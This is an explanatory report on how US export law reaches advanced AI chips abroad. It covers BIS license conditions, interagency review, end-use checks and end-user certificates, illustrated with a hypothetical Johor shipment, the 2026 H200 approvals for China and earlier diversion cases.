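# Export license conditions and end-use checks on AI chips: how they work and whether they succeed where private contract terms fail

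## How US export law follows an AI chip abroad

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It writes the rules, issues or refuses licenses, posts officers abroad and penalizes violators. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), has covered advanced AI chips since October 2022. When BIS revised the chip rules a year later, it said their purpose was to restrict exports that would help China modernize its military and extend its surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

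BIS can write conditions into a license, such as limits on who may use the chips, and anyone who breaks a condition violates the EAR. It can also send an official to the buyer, before or after the export, to carry out an end-use check. Both tools depend on the claim that US law still governs a chip in another country, even when the company that holds it has never dealt with the US government.

### The statute

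Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defense authorization act. One stated policy of the reform act, which BIS quoted in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), is to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security. Section 1753 provides the legal authority for controls on exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, whether the person moving the item is American or foreign.

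The act also lets BIS adopt rules without first proposing them and waiting for comments, as agencies usually must. BIS defended this practice in 2023, arguing that a six-month delay to the first chip rules would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. The drawback is that the law keeps changing for the people who have to follow it. In January 2025 BIS published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export top-end chips to any country. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove the license requirement until November 19, 2026.

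### How a chip comes under the EAR

The regulations apply only to items "subject to the EAR". The simplest case is an item made in the United States, which remains subject to the EAR wherever it goes.

A partly US-built product can remain US-origin under export rules even when it is assembled abroad. BIS put a customer of Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license for specified items. Applied Materials then moved assembly and testing of partly US-built machines to South Korea and treated them as foreign-made. According to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey of recent cases, the company's compliance staff had used the "substantial transformation" test, which importers use to determine a product's country of origin. The EAR contain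 no such test. BIS treated the machines as US-origin, and in February 2026 the company and its Korean affiliate agreed to pay about $252 million.

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, even when an American company designed them. A foreign-made product can fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. For chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies mainly on foreign direct product rules, which extend the EAR to certain foreign goods made with US technology, software or tools. There are several of these rules, each covering a particular combination of items, destinations and users. The one for advanced computing is section 734.9(h). As worded by BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, it makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if the item meets both a product scope and a destination scope.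 To meet the product scope, the item must be a listed chip or computer, and it must either be the direct product of specified US technology or software or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Nearly any top AI chip is likely to meet the product scope, because leading chip factories everywhere rely on American design software and machines.

A German case shows how far US export law can reach. Two Bosch subsidiaries made sensor products and automotive software in German plants whose major components included equipment derived from US technology, and Bosch had "knowledge" that Huawei or its affiliates would be end users. According to Miller Chevalier, those two facts together meant that German products going to a Chinese company needed US licenses, and BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026.

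The chip rule covered chips bound for China in 2022, a few dozen countries in 2023, and the whole world in 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026 even as it scrapped the worldwide license requirement. A chip can therefore be subject to the EAR without needing a license. For example, a chip made in Taiwan can go to an ordinary Norwegian data center today without a license, but it is still subject to the EAR when it gets there, so anyone who later sends it on to Shanghai needs a license.

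### Holders who signed nothing

The Norwegian operator in that example may have bought from a reseller who bought from another reseller, and it has made no promise to the US government. The operator still has obligations because the statute regulates what people do with a class of items, regardless of how they acquired them. Much of environmental law works the same way. For example, whoever holds hazardous waste has duties about where it goes.

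The duty covers more than shipping. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to sell, buy, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. Read literally, it could require a data center to switch off chips that someone else exported unlawfully. BIS seems to have had this in mind in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance reminded exporters that Chinese-headquartered buyers need a license even outside China. It added that bona fide data-center operators did not, for the time being, have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips they already had.

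Other governments have disputed the principle that US export law follows goods abroad. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended its controls to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and the European Communities replied that goods and technology have no nationality in international law. The United States withdrew those measures within months but kept the principle. The objection still matters in practice because foreign courts need not enforce US export rules, and BIS cannot seize a server in Johor on its own authority. It can, however, fine a company that has assets or business in the United States, or cut a foreign company off from further American technology. US jurisdiction is therefore more effective against chip holders that have more to lose from these penalties.

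### The terms that decide who needs a license

An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country, so a server can become the subject of a new license requirement without leaving the building. (Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export too, but the license requirements for advanced chips leave that case out.)

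For a long time, renting out a chip counted as none of these. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS said that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully log in to one in a third country. BIS narrowed this gap only with its remote-access rule of November 2026.

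The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad that receives the item, and the end user is the one that receives and ultimately uses it. They are often the same company. A freight forwarder or other intermediary is neither, so BIS learns very little from a license application that names only a trading firm.

"Knowledge" is broader in the EAR than in ordinary speech and includes awareness of a high probability that something is so. BIS may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. For example, BIS alleged that Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, had "reason to know" that its customer was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List. To make it harder for sellers to claim ignorance, BIS publishes lists of "red flags", warning signs that a seller has to resolve before going ahead. The exporter's knowledge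 usually triggers license requirements that depend on what the buyer will do. But when a requirement depends on the destination, an exporter who ships without a license is civilly liable whatever it believed.

### Which chips

BIS gives each controlled item a classification number. Advanced chips fall under 3A090 and computers built around them under 4A090. Entries ending in ".z" cover products that contain such chips but belong to another category, such as servers with encryption. The main licensing provision, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the government's online eCFR, lists software and technology for these items as well as the hardware.

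What puts a chip in 3A090 is chiefly its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. These multiply-then-add steps make up most of the work in a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on. If a chip can work with several sizes, the highest result counts.

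Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its H200, but that figure assumes sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip many of the zeros. The EAR use the rate for dense matrices, which is half as high, at 989.5 trillion. Nvidia's figure already includes the formula's factor of 2 because it counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits the H200 does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, which gives the same TPP. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at a lower precision.

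The top tier, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip has enough performance per square millimeter of silicon. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold but below 21,000. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has been willing to consider sales to China of chips below that ceiling case by case, if the applicant meets certain conditions. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips and requires a license for fewer destinations.

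### Which destinations in December 2026

The current map comes mostly from two rules. One is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, which writes "super intelligence" where earlier ones had "artificial intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to. The other, from July, is the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). For 3A090.a chips and the servers that contain them, an exporter, reexporter or transferor needs a license in these cases:

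- The destination is in Country Group D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) or D:5 (US arms embargo, China included), unless it is also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for close partners.
- The destination is Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.
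- The destination is the United Arab Emirates, unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are on an approved list. That list covers UAE government agencies, two UAE-based AI companies and certain American AI companies with their subsidiaries.
- The buyer, wherever it is, has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
- The seller has knowledge that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere, that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies of that last kind.

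An ordinary buyer in other destinations, such as Germany or Japan, needs no license. Separate controls on particular users and uses, including the Entity List, still apply there and to approved UAE buyers.

### One shipment

Suppose a server maker in Texas sells 100 servers, each with eight H200s, to a reseller in Singapore whose customer is a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor.

The Texan company has a contract with the reseller, and the reseller has another with the data center in Johor. Each may contain a clause against resale to China, but the Texan company has no contract with the data center.

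The data center next signs a certificate stating that it will be the end user, describing what the servers are for, and promising not to pass them on without permission. The seller relies on this certificate when it applies for a license, which it must do because the destination is Malaysia and the buyer is not American. The application must name the data center as the ultimate consignee. The reseller in Singapore is only an intermediary, regardless of how it is listed on the invoice.

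BIS can now ask for a pre-license check, in which an official tries to confirm that the data center exists and is what the applicant says it is. If satisfied, BIS issues the license, probably with conditions, and the servers ship. Some months later, an export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, may visit Johor for a post-shipment verification and look for the 100 servers.

Two years later, the data center wants newer machines and sells 40 of its old ones to a company across town. This sale is an in-country transfer, but it would be a reexport if the buyer were in Jakarta. Either way, the data center needs authorization from BIS, even though the Texan company applied for the original license and may not know about the sale.

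Much of this would not apply if the buyer or location were different. The seller would file a report instead of applying for a license if the data center in Johor belonged to an American cloud company, and would not have to do either for an ordinary buyer in Norway. Without a license there are no license conditions, so only the general rules on later sales and uses and the parties' own contracts limit what the operator does next. The public-law tools are therefore strongest where BIS already suspects diversion and weak across much of the rest of the market.

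The clause against resale in the reseller's contract is a private contract term, which only the parties and others with legal rights under the contract can enforce. BIS is not a party and cannot sue on it, but it can punish a breach of its own conditions and send someone to check on the chips. Do those powers in practice keep chips where they are supposed to be when private promises fail?

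## Writing conditions into a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can punish a buyer for breaking a license condition only if the condition is in writing. For AI chips, four government departments negotiate the wording with the company that wants to export. *Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which covers how BIS processes applications, sets the timetable.

### From application to license

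If the Texan server maker applies for its license to ship to Johor, BIS registers the application and then has nine days to check the classification, ask for missing documents, and either decide the case itself or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each department may review any application, but can tell BIS not to send it certain types. Defense is mainly interested in items controlled for national security and regional stability, and the main license requirement for AI chips is a regional stability control.

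The three departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department doesn't respond in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee chaired by a Commerce appointee. The chair listens to the departments, and sometimes to the applicant, and decides within 14 days. A department that disagrees has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. A department that still disagrees has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, which also votes within 11 days. The last appeal, again within five days, is to the President. The whole process adds up to 90 days,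 the limit for deciding an application or sending it to the President.

Many cases can take longer because the clock stops while BIS waits for someone else, such as an official carrying out a pre-license check or a foreign government that must give assurances. It also stops while the applicant considers conditions BIS has proposed. If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant what changes or restrictions, if any, would make it reconsider, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. A company about to lose a sale therefore has good reason to accept conditions and to persuade its foreign buyer to accept them too.

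The appeals give a dissenting department little help when the President has already taken a side. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that President Trump said in 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. A Defense official who opposed one of those licenses would ultimately have been appealing to Trump, and so would have had a better chance of influencing the license's conditions than of blocking it.

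### Conditions and their neighbors

Every BIS license issued since December 8, 2014 has included the same standard paragraph, which limits the license to the items, end uses and parties described in the application. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014), this was meant to remove conditions that only repeated the EAR. BIS stopped routinely writing "no military end use" or "no resale or transfer" into licenses, because a license does not cover a use or resale that the applicant never asked for. A license without any conditions can still be narrow. If the Texan company's application names one data center in Johor, the license does not allow it to ship to a second one, even if no condition forbids it.

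A license condition imposes a requirement on the parties named in the license, and anyone who breaks it violates the EAR. BIS also attaches "riders", which contain explanations or reminders. A rider creates no new duty, but it puts the exporter on notice, so the exporter will find it harder to plead ignorance later.

A certification is a statement the applicant makes to get the license. If it is false or misleading, or hides a material fact, the license is void from the day BIS issued it. This rule works well for statements about the present, such as a chip's speed. But an exporter can honestly certify that a buyer will screen its customers, and the buyer can stop screening a year later. It is then less clear that anyone has broken the law, unless the screening was part of what the license authorized or BIS also made it a condition.

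A license exception is a standing permission in the EAR to ship without applying for a license. An exporter that uses one must meet the exception's terms, but it has no license and therefore no license conditions.

A review policy describes how BIS will approach an application. BIS starts from the position that it will refuse under a "presumption of denial", but not under "case-by-case" review. The policy puts no duty on the buyer, and a license granted despite a presumption of denial is as valid as any other. The policy does affect who applies. When BIS moved some chips for China to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

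### Who is bound, and for how long

The company that receives the license is responsible for all the license's conditions except those directed at someone else. It must send the conditions in writing to each party they apply to and, if the license requires it, get a written acknowledgment back. BIS therefore relies on the exporter to inform the other parties. In the Johor sale, the Texan company would have to pass conditions to a data center with which it has no contract. If it never gets an acknowledgment, the data center could more easily claim it didn't know about the conditions.

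If another company in the same city later buys 40 of the old servers, the original license conditions do not apply to it because the license does not name it. BIS can attach new conditions when it authorizes the sale.

An exporter normally has four years to ship before a license expires, but Part 750 sets no general end date for the license's conditions. They end when the chips become eligible for a license exception or no longer need a license, although BIS can still punish earlier breaches. Certain approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates have not needed a license since July 2026, so any conditions they accepted in 2025 may already have lapsed without anyone at BIS deciding that they were no longer useful.

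BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice, and can order a shipment already in transit to be returned or unloaded. Part 750 gives it no comparable power over chips already running in a data center.

The ultimate consignee can change its address within the same country without a new license or any notice to BIS. That makes sense for a firm that moves offices, but it can complicate inspections when the firm has 800 AI chips. Unless a condition ties the chips to a particular building, the address in the license may be out of date when an official comes to inspect them.

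### Conditions that BIS removed

A condition can be removed even after the departments have agreed on it. For *Export Controls* (2025), Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, about seven licenses from which BIS had removed one or more conditions settled by the Operating Committee. The applications involved end users in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS had not consulted Defense, whose officials found out only when they looked up the old licenses as precedents for new applications. Officials from State and Energy also said that BIS had removed conditions without consulting them.

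BIS replied that two of the seven licenses did end up with conditions. It acknowledged removing conditions from the other five, and said those conditions did not comply with a memorandum it had sent to the departments in November 2014, when it introduced the standard paragraph. In three cases the conditions repeated the exporter's assurances. In the other two they concerned items or uses that the exporter had not requested or that did not apply to the transaction.

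BIS has a good argument about those last two, since a license doesn't need to forbid what it never allowed. The argument is weaker for the three that repeated assurances. An assurance about the buyer's future conduct may be hard to enforce by itself, but once it is a license condition, breaking it is plainly a violation. Defense also denied that the memorandum let BIS act alone, and its officials were not sure the other departments had ever agreed to it.

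Seven licenses are few compared with the 37,943 applications BIS processed in 2023, and Defense found them by chance, so they can't be used to estimate how common the practice was. But they show that the departments had no routine way to compare the license BIS issued with the one they had approved.

In 2023 BIS agreed to stop removing such conditions and to send them back for discussion between the departments. GAO doubted this would solve the problem, because in the seven cases BIS had removed the conditions after that discussion ended. GAO recommended that BIS consult the departments before changing conditions they had proposed, and that all four agree on written guidance. The Commerce Department accepted both recommendations.

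The auditors also found that reviewers often lacked the information they needed to write good conditions. BIS prepares reports on whether foreign buyers are genuine, but it keeps them on a classified website that few people in the other departments can open. Energy officials did not always know that a report existed. Some reviewers recommended denial just to start the dispute process, which let them see the rest of the file. Applications had grown by 53 percent in ten years, but the part of BIS that handles licensing had only one more position in 2024 than in 2013.

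### The January 2026 rule for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, is the most detailed public example of what BIS asks for in an AI chip sale. BIS previously reviewed applications to send chips like the H200 to China under a presumption of denial. Under the new rule, it reviews them case by case if the chip is below two ceilings and the exporter makes nine certifications.

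The first ceiling is a TPP of less than 21,000. The second is a total memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth is how fast data can move between the processor and its memory, and it matters because AI chips often spend much of their time waiting for data, especially when running a finished model. The H200 is well inside both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS gives as an example, only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000.

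The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. A shipment directly from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial, as does a sale to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before it can send them to China. That lets American officials and laboratories examine them. It also lets the government charge a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the country, as Reuters reported.

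BIS calls the nine requirements certifications, though several just oblige the applicant to supply information. They differ greatly in how easily anyone could notice a breach:

| What the applicant must do | Who could notice a breach, and when |
|---|---|
| Report US shipments to date and the chip's specifications, and explain any changes to the model | BIS, when it reads the application, for the specifications; the maker, from its sales records, for the shipments |
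| Show that exports will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from chips for US users | A US customer, when its order is late, though it may not know why; the chip factory, when it schedules production |
| Show that exports to China and Macau will stay within 50 percent of US shipments | BIS, from export filings, and the maker, from its sales records, as each shipment leaves |
| Confirm that the chips are not for military, weapons or blacklisted users, on site or remotely | The data center, once the chips are running; possibly US intelligence |
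| Submit the buyer's procedures for screening customers | BIS, before export, if the procedures are poor; the data center, later, if staff ignore them |
| List intended remote users that are located or headquartered in China or seven other places | The data center, when it opens an account for someone who is not on the list |
| Verify that a cloud provider will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users, or give barred parties access to them | The provider and the recipient, at the time; the public, if the provider publishes the model |
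| Describe the site's physical security | An official who visits after delivery |
| Have an independent US laboratory review every shipment | The laboratory and BIS, before export |

BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. But it may approve a sale before it has seen them, because an applicant can get case-by-case review by promising to submit them before export.

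The laboratory that tests the chips must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. No company from China or another D:5 country may control it. The laboratory checks that the chips are no more powerful than the applicant claims, and it may test a sample as long as it chooses the sample itself. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time. The test is probably the easiest of the nine requirements to enforce, because an outsider checks the chips while they are still on US soil. But it covers only what the chips can do, so it would not help if a genuine H200 later reached the wrong user.

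**The 50 percent cap.** The cap compares the total computing power of a given chip model sent to China and Macau with the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States:

total TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × total TPP shipped to US users

Suppose US customers have bought 800,000 H200s. Their TPP is 800,000 × 15,832, or about 12.7 billion. The cap is half of that, about 6.3 billion, which is the TPP of 400,000 H200s. If exporters have already sent 150,000 to China, they can send 250,000 more. When only one model is involved, the TPP cancels out, so the cap is half the number of chips US customers have bought.

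The US total includes all sales since the model first shipped. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have a US total of zero, so it could not be exported under this policy. BIS can count exports from exporters' filings, but it depends on the chip's maker for the US total. A reseller that applies for its own license may not know either number.

The requirements on remote users and trained models deal most directly with misuse, but compliance with them is the hardest to observe. For a Chinese cloud company, the list of intended remote users in China could include nearly all its customers, and it would change every day. The rule does not require anyone to update the list after the application, so BIS would have to make updates a license condition.

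Alibaba lets anyone download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of its Qwen models. Read literally, the requirement on trained models would stop Alibaba from doing this with a model trained on licensed H200s unless BIS agreed, because it would be passing the weights to users it had never disclosed. Anyone could see that Alibaba had published the weights, but an outsider would find it hard to prove which chips had trained the model.

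### What BIS approved, and what arrived

BIS does not normally publish its licenses, so outsiders can rarely see which certifications it has turned into binding conditions. Rep. Meeks's office explains that the Export Control Reform Act entitles the chair and the senior minority member of the relevant congressional committees to receive license applications, approvals and conditions on request. Congress could therefore be another check on BIS if one of these members asks for them.

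On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made some of these records public. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved, 879,868. If the 50 percent cap applied to all the approved chips, US users would need to have bought at least 1.76 million of the same models.

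EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers. Nvidia got approval to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD got approval to sell 75,000 each to DiDi, Kuaishou, a ByteDance subsidiary and a Tencent subsidiary. The repeated figure of 75,000 looks like a standard limit on each supplier's sales to each buyer.

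Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr adds that some approved buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The Pentagon's list is separate from the EAR's definition of a military end user, so these licenses do not automatically contradict the certification against military use. But much then depends on that certification, and the buyer is best placed to know whether it is true. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible fronts for chip smuggling for help with its sales.

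The tables are dated May 11, 2026, and mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped". Deliveries did start later, but slowly:

- In February the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
- In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, described exports so far as "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. His estimate covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.
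- In August the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent after Beijing granted import licenses, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported.
- On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. She added that it was no longer shipping them, and did not explain why.

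Much of the supply seems to have stopped in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage there because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Reuters reported that several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with the other figures. At least 300,000 of the chips in the House records are AMD's, which leaves fewer than 580,000 for Nvidia. If the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 H200s, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. BIS approved more buyers after May, and Nvidia may not have booked all the stored chips as sales, which could explain some of the difference, but the estimate may also be too high.

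Beijing's import policy has probably done more than any US license condition to keep H200s out of Chinese data centers. Relatively few licensed chips have run there, and only for a few months, so there is hardly any evidence yet on whether buyers keep their promises about remote users and trained models.

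## Taking the buyer's written promise: end-user certificates and their record

The data center in Johor has to convince people in Texas and Washington that it will keep 100 servers for itself, normally with an end-user certificate. *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths 2010), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study, defines this as a document, issued by or for the end user, that identifies at least the goods, the destination country and the end user. It may also contain promises about use and resale. The Johor certificate would list the servers and the data center's address, and a manager would sign it.

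People often use "certificate" for several documents that differ in who stands behind them:

| Document | Who issues it | What the issuer vouches for | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | The private buyer | Its identity, intended use and resale plans | The buyer lies, or changes its mind |
| Government certificate | A government, for a state buyer or, in China's case, for a company's purchase | The end user and end use, with official backing | A corrupt official signs, or the government favors the diversion |
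| Import certificate | The importing country's government, or a body such as a chamber of commerce | That the buyer intends to import a stated quantity | The buyer resells after importing |
| Delivery verification | The importing country's authorities | That the shipment arrived | The goods leave again the next day |

Import certificates date from the 1950s, when the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The buyer's government certified before the export that the buyer meant to import the goods, and could confirm afterwards that they had arrived. An older version of the US rules, reproduced by OMB.report, lists India, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom among the countries whose buyers might need an import certificate. BIS has since dropped the requirement for most dual-use goods. From the two documents, BIS would have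 known that 100 servers reached Johor, but not that the data center sold 40 of them two years later.

Someone also has to check that the signature is real, usually the exporting country's licensing authority or its embassy. Sweden went further than most. According to Bromley and Griffiths, it printed its own certificates on banknote paper and had signed copies sent back through its embassy in the buyer's country. This makes forgery harder, but it doesn't stop a genuine manager from signing a false statement.

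### The American forms

The standard US form is the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser, in which the buyer describes its business, states whether it will use or resell the goods, and promises to report any change of plan. For destinations other than China, eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires the form when the application includes "600 series major defense equipment", a class of expensive military goods that Commerce licenses. AI servers for Malaysia are not in that class, so the Texan company can use its own template, and its lawyers will largely decide what the data center promises, unless BIS asks for something more specific.

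China has its own form, the End-User Statement. According to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, the exporter asks the importer to obtain it from the Ministry of Commerce in Beijing. The EAR require it for computers that need a license, whatever their price, and for most other licensed goods when the order is worth more than $50,000. A rack of AI servers would therefore need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also require a statement in other cases. It does not require one for Hong Kong, although exporting advanced chips there requires a license, as it does for mainland China.

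This form took roughly its present shape in June 2007, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) revised the requirement. The same rule created the Validated End User program, under which approved buyers make their own certifications.

A Chinese End-User Statement gives BIS an official endorsement from the same government whose military the chip controls are supposed to hold back. The statement still has some use because it commits a ministry to a named user and a stated purpose. But Beijing also learns about the purchase in advance and can block the sale by refusing to sign.

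### Europe and the Wassenaar list

In the European Union, national authorities license dual-use exports under a common regulation. Since 2021 it has normally required an end-use statement for an individual license, though an authority may waive it. The EU has been more specific about weapons. *New EU approach to end-user certificates ‘will reduce risk of SALW diversion’* (WorldECR, 2021) reports a decision on common features for end-user certificates, but the decision covers only small arms, light weapons and their ammunition.

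The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, keeps a non-binding list of assurances that governments can ask for. Bromley and Griffiths compared the 2005 version of the list with guidance from the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). They were writing about small arms, and the EU guidance covers military exports, so their comparison is only indirect evidence of dual-use practice.

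The three sets of guidance agree on the basics, such as the parties' names, the goods, the quantity, the destination, the use and a signature. All three also offer a ban on re-export and a promise to confirm delivery as optional extras. Only the Wassenaar list includes these four:

- The buyer will install the goods at its own premises, or will be their only user.
- The buyer will allow officials to verify the goods on site.
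- The buyer will re-export only with permission from its own country's licensing authority.
- The buyer will not move the goods to another location in the same country.

Three of these would make AI servers much easier to inspect. The one on re-export is weaker than the American rule, which requires BIS's permission whatever the buyer's government decides.

The guidance also differs from the EAR on who counts as an end user. The Wassenaar list includes a firm that resells goods on its local market, while the EAR excludes mere intermediaries. A reseller in Singapore could therefore sign as end user honestly under the Wassenaar definition and still make a false statement under the EAR, so a careful exporter defines the term in the certificate.

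### What a signature changes in law

In the United States, a buyer's statement on an official export form has more legal force than an ordinary business letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* incorporates the certifications on its forms, including the consignee's, into the Export Administration Regulations. A separate provision forbids anyone to make a false statement to BIS, directly or through someone else. This covers a foreign buyer that lies to a U.S. exporter, knowing that the exporter will repeat the lie in a license application.

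The EAR also treat a statement made to BIS as continuing, so the person who made it must report any material change. Suppose the data center signs honestly in 2026 and decides in 2027 to rent its servers to a buyer it had promised to exclude. The company breaks the law if it doesn't report that change.

A certificate protects the exporter too. BIS lets a seller rely on what its customer says and repeat it in an application, unless red flags oblige the seller to look further. Honest exporters need a rule like this because they can't thoroughly investigate every customer. But it also gives less scrupulous exporters a reason to collect signatures and avoid asking questions. Whether the certificate protects them depends largely on whether investigators can later show that they ignored a red flag.

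Within the buyer's country, the effect of a written promise depends on local law. Singapore, for example, does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), so it will not prosecute a company merely for breaking American export rules. It does prosecute fraud, and lying to obtain a server can be fraud even if exporting that server to Malaysia is legal.

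### Earlier diversions

In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, shipped four nine-axis milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Such machines can shape propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter, and CoCom barred their sale to the Soviet Union. Toshiba Machine had told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting simpler two-axis machines.

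An employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to CoCom in December 1985. The ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial, and Japanese police did not act until 1987. The next year a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two managers suspended sentences. Prosecutors had run out of time to bring charges over the nine-axis machines themselves. Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. The seller made the false statement, which was about the goods, so even an honest certificate from the shipyard might not have exposed it.

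The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold equipment for enriching uranium. A Malaysian engineering firm made centrifuge parts for a company in Dubai and, according to Malaysian police, believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no general law on dual-use exports at the time, so checking the stated end use was largely left to the companies. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where inspectors found the parts on their way to Libya. Malaysia held the middleman, B. S. A. Tahir, without trial until 2008. German and Swiss courts convicted several suppliers, and Pakistan pardoned Khan.

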